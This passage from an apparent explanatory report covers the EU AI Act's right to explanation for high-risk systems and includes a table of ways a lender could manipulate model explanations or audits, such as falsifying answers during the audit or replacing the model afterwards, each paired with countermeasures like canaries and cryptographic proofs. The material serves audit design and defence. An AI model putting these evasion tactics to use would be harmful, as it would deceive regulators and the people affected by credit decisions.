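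On that reading, the right to an explanation already applies, but only to high-risk systems. The provision that classifies Annex III systems as high-risk has been delayed, so a lender could argue that it owes nobody an explanation under Article 86 until December 2027.

Technical standards could eventually provide more detail about the data. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, lists only one published standard for high-risk systems, on quality management. The others are still in development.

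### Which arrangement stops which manipulation

| Manipulation | What stops or exposes it | What is not enough |
|---|---|---|
| Altering the explanation data | Data the auditor collects; checks of committed rows against outside records | A commitment or a zero-knowledge proof alone |
| Choosing true rows that mislead | Data the auditor collects; random draws from a complete, committed dataset | Checking that each row is true |
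| Regrouping a feature's values | Groups that the auditor sets | Random draws of rows |
| Giving harmless answers to unrealistic queries | Queries that look like ordinary cases; code and weights; a readable model | Independent data; a proof that the explanation is correct |
| Explaining a surrogate | Comparison with real decisions; a proof that links the decision and the explanation to one model | High fidelity |
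| Falsifying answers during the audit | Canaries, if the company falsifies enough answers | Hiding the audit set without canaries |
| Replacing the model after the audit | A proof with every decision; regular statistics from real decisions | A single audit with few queries |
| Rerunning an explanation until it looks harmless | Fixed settings and random numbers from both sides | Repeating the company's calculation |
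| Reordering scores | A proof with every decision; submitting the same person in different batches | SHAP values and demographic parity |
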